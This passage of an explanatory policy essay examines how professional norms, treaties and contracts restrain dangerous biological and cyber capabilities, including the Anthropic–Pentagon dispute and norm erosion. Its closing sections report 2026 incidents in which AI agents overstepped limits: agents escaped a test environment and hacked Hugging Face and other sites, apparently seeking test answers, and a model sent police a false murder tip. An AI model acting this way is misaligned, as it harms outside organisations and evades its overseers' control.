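The Dutch government had more power over publication than the board did, because it required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing. Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* reports that Fouchier was prepared to publish without one. He eventually obtained the licence under protest, according to The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*, and *Science* published the paper in June 2012. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement. An appeal court later annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing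 life science research*.

Researchers remained divided. In 2014, after accidents at American government laboratories, one group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and could be done safely. A profession this divided can't shun anyone, because a researcher condemned by one side can still find collaborators on the other. The US government then paused funding for some of these experiments. Epstein points out that American policies up to 2024 covered only government-funded research, so a privately funded laboratory could have continued.

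### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Hardly any scientists defended him. An international summit had concluded three years earlier that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to the practice.

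He Jiankui's hospital partners, his university and the ethics reviewers could all have refused to let him edit human embryos, but a Chinese court later found that he had used forged ethics documents. Several American scientists knew of his plans. Some urged him not to go ahead, but none alerted the public, and peer pressure failed to stop him while the children could still have been protected. Afterwards his university dismissed him, and the court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The professional norm determined how other scientists reacted, but the prison sentence came from medical law.

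The newest biological norm is against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape immune systems and natural predators. They called on researchers not to create one and on funders not to pay for attempts. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the project.

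The rule is to make no mirror bacteria at all, and Schelling thought "none" was the easiest limit to keep. Funders can refuse grants, and the few suppliers of large mirror-image molecules could refuse orders. Scientists also give up little, since they can still study smaller mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs. But the scientists who proposed the rule thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had a real opportunity to break it.

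### Two customs in computer security

Security researchers settled on their rule for publishing software flaws only after a long dispute. In the 1990s, software companies often ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them. Many researchers responded by publishing every detail, which forced the companies to act but also informed attackers. Under the compromise, called coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports the flaw privately and sets a deadline, after which the researcher can publish even if the company has done nothing. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for such reports, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero team made 90 days a common standard after 2014.

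The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw and lets the researcher credibly threaten to publish it. A researcher who publishes early may lose a cash reward and the goodwill of future employers, and a company that does nothing faces bad publicity. But usually nobody can make a researcher report a flaw, so the custom mainly governs people who have already decided to help. Researchers can often legally sell flaws to brokers instead, and in 2019 one broker publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone.

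Testers who break into a client's systems follow a stricter custom of first getting written permission that specifies which systems they may attack and when. Without it, running the same commands is usually a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain. Even an honest mistake about who can give permission can lead to arrest. In 2019 sheriff's officers in Iowa arrested two testers inside a county courthouse and jailed them overnight, although the state's court administration had hired them. The sheriff argued that the state had no right to authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

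Working testers seldom risk breaking the custom that criminal law backs. Disclosure depends much more on money and reputation, and someone who sells flaws anonymously can ignore both.

### Asking cryptographers to submit their papers

Around 1980 the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to establish a professional standard where its legal powers were doubtful. Academics had begun publishing strong encryption methods, and the agency feared that foreign governments would use them. A study group with members from universities and the NSA recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraints unnecessary.

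Some researchers took part, and the agency seldom objected to what they sent. The arrangement faded as the field grew. Participating authors had to accept the judgement of an agency that kept its reasons secret, and they got almost nothing in return. Researchers abroad had even less reason to cooperate. Berg's committee, by contrast, had asked biologists to act on a danger they could assess for themselves.

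### What the protein designers promised

The best-known professional commitment on AI and biology came out of a meeting at the University of Washington in October 2023. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries initially signed it, pledging to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm". The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* puts the 2024 total at over 170 research team leaders, including the institute's director, David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize that year.

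Signatories sign as individuals. *Responsible Use of AI* (2026), a statement by the AI drug-design company Generate:Biomedicines, notes that several of the company's senior people have signed, but their signatures don't bind the company. GeekWire reported that researchers at Google DeepMind, which built the protein-structure program AlphaFold, were not among the early signatories, though Google has its own AI principles.

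*Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* lists ten voluntary commitments. Signatories promise to evaluate the risks of their models, report worrying research, buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, and review the commitments regularly. According to The Decoder, they generally favour open access to their tools but accept limits on systems with unresolved risks. The pledge sets no capability level at which a signatory must withhold a tool, so two signatories could in good faith reach opposite decisions about the same model.

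Nobody appears to have published a check on whether the signatories comply. Epoch AI's finding that few biological models had safeguards suggests that the pledge hadn't yet changed the field's practices much, but it doesn't measure compliance, because many of those developers never signed and the pledge doesn't require safeguards in every model. The abstract of the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a follow-up meeting in January 2025, recommends DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences and further study of the tools' risks and benefits. Both would be useful, but neither would show whether a signatory had broken a promise. The promise about DNA suppliers would be the easiest to audit, because every purchase produces an invoice.

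### Who could discipline an AI engineer?

Most of the levers that biologists have used are weaker against an engineer at a leading AI company.

| Lever | Academic biologist | Engineer at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | None needed for most laboratory work | None |
| Employer | University committees can refuse an experiment | The company can dismiss people who break its rules, but a rival may hire them |
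| Funder | Public agencies can withdraw grants | Investors and customers, who often pay for more capability |
| Publication | Journals can refuse a paper | The company can profit from unpublished work |
| Supplier | DNA companies can refuse an order | Cloud companies can refuse computing power, though some developers own data centres |
| Reputation | A small field remembers a breach | Outsiders rarely learn who built what |

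Easy movement between employers also protects engineers who refuse a task. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took up the work. Engineers can therefore put pressure on one employer, but they'd need much wider agreement to prevent a capability from being developed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, which helps others detect dangerous work but doesn't help engineers refuse to do it.

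Security testers are easier to discipline than the engineers who build the models. When a trusted-access programme requires professional accreditation, the accrediting body can discipline a tester by withdrawing it, which also removes the tester's eligibility for access.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, propose that AI researchers take on a different kind of professional duty, helping to develop ways of verifying agreements on military AI. Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked alike from outside. Specialists built a detector that distinguished them by their neutron emissions. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to infer what a model might do from its internal workings, but their methods don't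 yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

The argument is persuasive about who has the necessary skills, since diplomats can't invent such a test. But inspectors could use the neutron detector because the treaty gave them access to the missiles. AI researchers could build an excellent test for hacking ability and still have no right to run it on another company's unreleased model. Fujimoto and Benz also focus on military uses, where governments are the customers, so their proposal would do less to stop a criminal from using a commercial model.

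### Whom does self-regulation serve?

During the Asilomar meeting, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and it wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Fredrickson reports that the conference never formally discussed the letter.

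The critics had reason for suspicion. Berg chose the participants, and the reporters he invited had to hold their stories until the meeting ended. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. The warning made them more determined to agree on rules of their own. Some of the scientists also had money at stake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension in the field between safety concerns and commercial hopes. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had both signed the call for the pause, and in November 1974, while it was in effect, Stanford applied for a patent on a gene-splicing method they had invented. Members of Congress later introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

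Defenders can reply that in 1973 hardly anyone outside the field knew there was a danger, so waiting for the public would have meant doing the experiments first. The insiders also restricted their own work before anybody else's. The NIH committee that took over from them grew more open. Cook-Deegan cites the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who credited the committee's success in reviewing gene therapy partly to public meetings, rotating membership, and members from law, ethics and consumer advocacy. The committee also chose experts who weren't direct competitors of the scientists they judged.

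The reply works better for that committee than for the conference. The protein designers still resemble the conference more, since they wrote their own commitments and judge for themselves whether they have kept them. They could answer much of the objection by letting people from outside the field inspect their DNA orders and risk evaluations and publish the results.

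## Will governments accept limits on their own use?

Export controls and professional standards restrict companies and individuals, but governments also use these capabilities, and they treat biological weapons and hacking very differently. Nearly 190 states have renounced biological weapons by treaty, while no treaty requires states to give up hacking, and the United States, Britain and others openly maintain military units for it.

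Governments find hacking useful almost every day, mostly for spying, which international law doesn't clearly prohibit. Cyber norms therefore restrict targets and conduct rather than the capability itself. For example, a state may keep its hackers but shouldn't have them attack another country's hospitals. A norm against autonomous cyber-offence would require states to give up much more, because any state that is free to hack will want to use the best available AI.

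### Eleven voluntary norms

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Most of them ask for cooperation, such as helping a country under attack, protecting one's own infrastructure and encouraging people to report software flaws. Three are mainly prohibitions. A state should not:

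- knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts
- damage critical infrastructure that serves the public
- attack another country's computer emergency response teams, or use its own to attack others

Under another norm, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious hacking tools. This norm comes closest to limiting capability, but states can follow it without giving up their own tools.

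The infrastructure norm covers only activity that breaks a state's obligations under international law and intentionally damages infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Spying on a power company doesn't damage or disrupt it, and a state that plants hidden access in a power grid for use in a future crisis can argue that it hasn't damaged anything yet. The norm therefore bans only some operations against infrastructure, which makes it much closer to Schelling's "some gas" than to "no gas".

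A later UN working group, open to all member states, finished its work in July 2025 without making any of the norms binding. It agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, with regular meetings and a review every five years. The forum will have specialised groups, including one on helping poorer countries build their defences. It decides by consensus, so a government accused of an attack can block any finding against it.

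### What states did next

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on states to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over that attack and over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. The White House estimated its damage at about $10 billion.

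In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside communications, energy, transport and water systems, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies thought the hackers were preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis. China denied involvement. Even if the agencies are right, China may have stayed within the wording of the infrastructure norm.

The best evidence for compliance comes from a narrower promise that Presidents Obama and Xi made in September 2015, when they agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security firm FireEye found that intrusions by China-based groups had dropped sharply. But the drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so American indictments and a reorganisation of the Chinese military may explain much of it. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of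 breaking the promise.

None of this shows how states would have behaved without the norms, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. The public record also covers Western operations less fully, since Western governments and security firms make most of the accusations. Governments do usually deny attacks on civilian infrastructure, which suggests that they expect some bad consequences from admitting to them, though evidently not enough to stop the attacks.

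### Hacking tools for sale

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools, such as spyware that takes over a phone. In April 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed its voluntary code of practice. The code's recommendations for governments are to control exports, avoid irresponsible sellers, and put their own agencies' use of such tools under legal limits and oversight. Under the code, police and intelligence services can still use the tools legitimately.

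The United States had already gone further in one respect when President Biden barred federal agencies in 2023 from using commercial spyware that threatened American security or that foreign governments had misused. His order didn't cover tools the agencies had built themselves, so the National Security Agency lost very little. Agencies that can't build their own have more reason to want an exception, and in 2025 the immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with the spyware maker Paragon.

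### The Pentagon and two forbidden uses

A supplier can also try to limit how a government uses its technology. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

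Anthropic's usage policy for military work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, it allowed the military to use Anthropic's models for offensive cyber operations. Yet three months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The two prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon did with the model.

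In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance laws were written without anticipating what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

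Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an article about a later CNBC interview with a Pentagon official, notes that the government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

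The Pentagon's most persuasive argument is that the decision should belong to an elected government, which answers for its wars. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to either limit. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. The government backed away from that claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

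Anthropic replied that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, and that operational decisions belonged to the military. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government's conduct made the security concern look doubtful. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security a few days before calling it a risk. The day after the formal determination, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

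Michael has since described the disagreement more broadly. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court record describes only two remaining limits, so he may have meant the company's ordinary terms.

### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a statute about sabotage by an "adversary". She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

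Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority decided that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. It did not require hostile intent. It also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, whereas Judge Lin had seen punishment for speech. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

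On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court doesn't appear to have decided yet. The second designation remains in force, and Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the first.

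### What a supplier can hold

Anthropic has kept its two limits, but the Pentagon hasn't accepted them. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, and he apologised for the memo. A supplier can decline to take part, as Google did with Project Maven, but the government can usually find another.

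OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, and retired senior officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A norm needs that kind of support, but these people weren't negotiating contracts. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice.

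Anthropic withstood the consequences of refusing and went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts could hardly have taken the risk. The appeals ruling increases the risk, because the government can now treat a supplier's restriction as a security threat without showing bad intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

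That could easily include restrictions on biology or hacking. Part of the evidence against Anthropic was that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem, but the court still counted the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A biology filter with many false alarms will produce more such refusals, so a developer that sells to the government now has an extra reason to loosen it, at least for official users.

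### Red lines on paper

Scientists and campaigners have proposed international limits, or red lines, for both governments and companies. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing that listed five red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asks governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, and it offers examples but leaves the final choice to governments. The Athens Roundtable is an annual meeting on AI and the rule of law, organised by the non-profit The Future Society. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the Roundtable's 2025 report and the *International AI Safety Report* for a list of the dangers peculiar to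 general-purpose models.

| Proposal | Cyber | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | No AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
| Global Call, 2025 (examples) | No uncontrolled release of cyber-offensive agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | No deployment of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction or violate the two conventions |
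| Athens Roundtable report, 2025, as Schwab and colleagues cite it | Offensive cyber capability, listed as a danger | Meaningful uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, listed as a danger |

The Beijing statement limits what an AI system can do, whoever owns it. Developers have probably exceeded its cyber limit already, since a model that can take over AISI's hardened test network for $168 could presumably cause serious losses at a real company. The Global Call's example is easier for a government to accept because it prohibits only uncontrolled release, so a military that kept its hacking agents under control would comply.

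The wording on weapons is much more consistent, and two of the proposals take it partly from treaties that most states have already joined. Governments would have little trouble agreeing to this wording for biological weapons, but nuclear weapons are harder. Read literally, the Beijing statement would bar nuclear-armed states from using AI to design their own warheads, and none of them has offered to accept that.

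With the Global Call's deadline only weeks away, no such agreement appears to be close. National law doesn't fill much of the gap. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, a sample that includes the European Union but not the United States or China. They looked for duties to assess risks, evaluate models, observe prohibitions and report serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

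The prohibitions follow much the same pattern as the UN's cyber norms. They restrict what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities generally have to wait for harm before they can enforce them. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The study is a draft, and one of its authors works at The Future Society, which helped to organise the Global Call. The finding that the share of binding law is low is somewhat more credible because it is uncomfortable for that campaign.

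Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of these gaps at home before anyone agrees on international red lines. They also describe the opposing view of the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks international rules can't bind a US government that regards control over its AI development as a strategic necessity. He wants these countries to focus on how people use AI within their borders. Either approach could restrict companies but would do little about the major powers' own use. Even the EU's AI Act, the strongest law in the sample, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

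### Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The governments planned another exchange by November.

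An incident channel could be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank, a quick message could persuade Beijing that nobody in Washington ordered the attack. But a channel doesn't limit either side's capabilities, and neither government appears to have accepted such a limit in the dialogue so far.

The US and Chinese governments have accepted one limit on their own use of AI. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese scholar Zheng Lefeng calls the agreement largely symbolic but takes it as evidence that rivals can agree where the danger is unacceptable to both. Both governments also gave up little by agreeing, because neither had shown any wish to let an AI launch its missiles.

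Zheng takes part in Track II dialogues that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Participants in these unofficial talks can explore ideas without committing their governments. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes that the United States and China agree on common safeguards for cyber, chemical and biological requests, share information about people who try to misuse models, and set up an emergency channel. The common safeguards would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which a terrorist refused by an American model turns to a Chinese one.

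All the contributors who replied to Chan support cooperation, but they have different reservations. Qi Haotian wants small, practical steps that don't hold back poorer countries' development. Michael O'Hanlon doubts that such measures will be enough while the great powers are preparing to use the same technologies against each other. Zheng thinks two countries can't contain something so cheap and widespread, and hopes they will bring in other countries.

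Zheng also explains why cooperation here is easier than in arms control. It depends less on mutual restraint than on a shared interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from third parties, who take no part in the negotiations. Each government can order its companies to refuse terrorists while its own agencies keep an unrestricted model, so neither becomes weaker relative to the other. Neither has to let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories.

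The repeated game between two developers gives a rough idea of how much this helps. In that game, a secret breach was worth 5 a month and restraint was worth 3. A government that secretly helped terrorists get a weapon would gain very little, since the terrorists might use it anywhere. If that breach were worth only 3.2 a month and took three months to detect, each side would need to value next month about 45% as much as this one for restraint to hold, down from about 79%.

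In 2004 the UN Security Council set a precedent for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep these weapons from non-state groups. The five permanent members could impose this duty on every state because it let them keep their own nuclear weapons.

Cyber-offence fits this model less well, because governments use private hackers. Files leaked in 2024 showed the Chinese company i-Soon selling hacking services to police and state security agencies. Russia has long tolerated criminal gangs that extort foreign companies. In January 2022 it arrested members of one such gang, REvil, and said it had acted at America's request, but cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Governments could therefore easily sign a promise to keep AI hacking tools from "non-state actors",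 but it would be hard to apply because each could describe its own contractors as part of the state. A government is less likely to use private groups for biological weapons, because a pathogen it lent them could spread among its own people.

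## What happens to a restriction after it is broken?

People eventually break almost every rule, including rules that last for centuries. The norm against theft survives even though people steal, because nearly everyone still regards stealing as wrong. Norm erosion is the weakening of a shared rule through exceptions, reinterpretation or violations that have no consequences for the violator. To judge whether a breach shows erosion, we also need to know how the violator explains the act and how others respond.

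### Denying, excusing and defending

A government that breaks a rule can deny the act, excuse it or defend it. Denial leaves the rule intact, since a government has no reason to deny something that is allowed. A government that excuses the act also accepts the rule, but the next violator can cite the same excuse. A government that defends the act as right challenges the rule itself.

The political scientists Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, draw a similar distinction between two kinds of dispute. In the first, the parties accept the rule but argue about whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there, which usually makes the rule clearer. In the second, they argue about whether anyone should follow the rule at all, which tends to weaken it over time. The dispute over the ban on commercial whaling shifted from the first kind to the second, and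 the ban lost standing. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later comparison of six norms, found the same pattern, as long as disputes over a rule's application did not become permanent.

On this view, a violation can even strengthen a norm. This may happen if the United States tortures prisoners but presents the torture as an exception, and other countries condemn it. But words alone can't sustain a rule that hardly anyone follows. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable while the parties still call violations violations and compliance stays comparatively high.

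Panke and Petersohn put more weight on punishment, arguing in 2012 that erosion starts with violations that nobody punishes. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they used six case studies to examine why some norms die while others only narrow. A norm is in danger when its challengers are stronger than its defenders. Such a norm tends to die if it is precise and circumstances are changing, because its wording leaves no room for reinterpretation. If it is vague and circumstances are stable, it tends to survive with a narrower scope.

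This finding complicates Schelling's case for simple, conspicuous limits, because their clarity may also make them more likely to collapse once a strong party wants to cross them. The 1930 rule protecting merchant crews from submarines was very clear but still failed in wartime.

Panke and Petersohn counted the submarine rule among the dead norms. *Why norms rarely die* disputes that verdict and several like it, because compliance goes up and down, interpretations shift and parties create exceptions without abandoning a rule. Part of the disagreement is about what "dead" means, since a norm that survives with enough exceptions to permit most attacks does little to protect the people on the ships.

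### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The Syrian government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels, and its ally Russia disputed the evidence. Neither claimed that a government may gas its opponents. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and agreed to give up its stockpile.

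*Taboo or Not Taboo* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) argued that the outcry had reinforced the norm overall, and contrasted it with the muted response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s. The comparison also suggests that a norm can recover from neglect, since governments agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention only a few years after Iraq's attacks.

The penalties after Ghouta were patchy. According to E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, the United States, France and Britain never carried out the strikes they had discussed, the UN Security Council couldn't agree on a process for assigning blame, and prosecutions looked unlikely. Syria went on using chemical weapons. After sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, President Trump ordered a cruise missile strike on a Syrian airbase. Good Authority called the sarin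 attack another blow to the norm, but didn't expect chemical weapons to become routine in future wars.

The rule came closest to failing with chlorine, which is used to purify drinking water and which the convention forbids only as a weapon. Syrian forces dropped it repeatedly, and foreign governments generally reacted less strongly than they did to sarin. Enforcement later improved. Although Russia blocked the renewal of a UN-backed investigation in 2017, in 2018 the convention's members gave their own inspectors the power to identify those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

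The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) treats repeated use of these weapons as erosion of the norm. It points to North Korea's use of the nerve agent VX and to the 2018 poisoning in England of the former spy Sergei Skripal, which Britain attributed to Russia and Russia denied. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, however, would see that denial as a sign that the norm still has some force. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) observes that scholars often reach competing conclusions because they measure different things.

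Both readings can be right. The norm survived the Syrian war, and most governments kept to it, though few had much use for gas. But it did very little to protect Syrians from their own government's chemical attacks.

### Signs of erosion

A rule can erode when people openly challenge it, when exceptions to it accumulate, or when people come to treat the forbidden act as routine, and each kind of erosion leaves different evidence.

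| Route | Observable sign | What it would look like for autonomous cyber-offence |
|---|---|---|
| Open challenge | A party publicly defends the act in principle or renounces the rule | A developer claims that its agents may enter other people's systems during tests |
| Growth of exceptions | New violators cite exemptions that earlier ones obtained | Policies exempt more and more internal models from monitoring |
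| Redefinition as routine | People stop calling the act a violation or asking for an explanation | Release notes list break-ins alongside ordinary software faults |

Open challenge is the easiest to notice, though it can be civil. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its pledge to pause and argued that such a promise made little sense for one company alone. Redefinition is the hardest to notice, because the sign is that an expected reaction doesn't come.

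### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models when hundreds of AI agents running on them escaped the test environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

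OpenAI's agents also reached the code library RubyGems, Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI warned dozens of other organisations that agents had entered their systems, and that California says some agents reached employees' names, addresses and birth dates. OpenAI apologised in September for the hacking of an Australian health data portal. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* says OpenAI also disclosed unexpected contact with the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

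On 9 October, Anthropic, which had already disclosed serious incidents of its own, published a further set. One of its models had used a public form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department and obtained public data that normally costs money. The false tip dated from 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover these cases until late September. Although police had filtered the tip out as spam, they called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

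The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that other technology companies have disclosed similar behaviour. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

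Nobody defends the break-ins in the explanations on record. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" about advanced agents without sufficient safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic described its October cases as less severe than some earlier ones, with "minimal real-world impact". Both companies admitted what happened and accepted that it shouldn't have. Anthropic's wording also plays down the harm, which may be fair for a form that nobody processed but would be a poor excuse for an intrusion.

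### When no user gave the order

Most restrictions on hacking models apply to customers and their requests. They couldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer had asked for it. The agents were pursuing a task in OpenAI's own test, and the main model was running with reduced safeguards.

Developers have a good reason to reduce safeguards for testing, because testers learn little about whether a model could write exploits if it refuses to write them. AISI switches safeguards off for the same reason. But the test environment and the people watching it are then almost the only protection for everyone else. An outside laboratory that runs a model with reduced safeguards takes on the same responsibility for protecting others.

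Laws written for people are hard to apply to these cases. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give police a false report, but Geo News notes that the law refers to "a person". The model isn't a person, and engineers who hadn't heard of the tip could hardly have known it was false.

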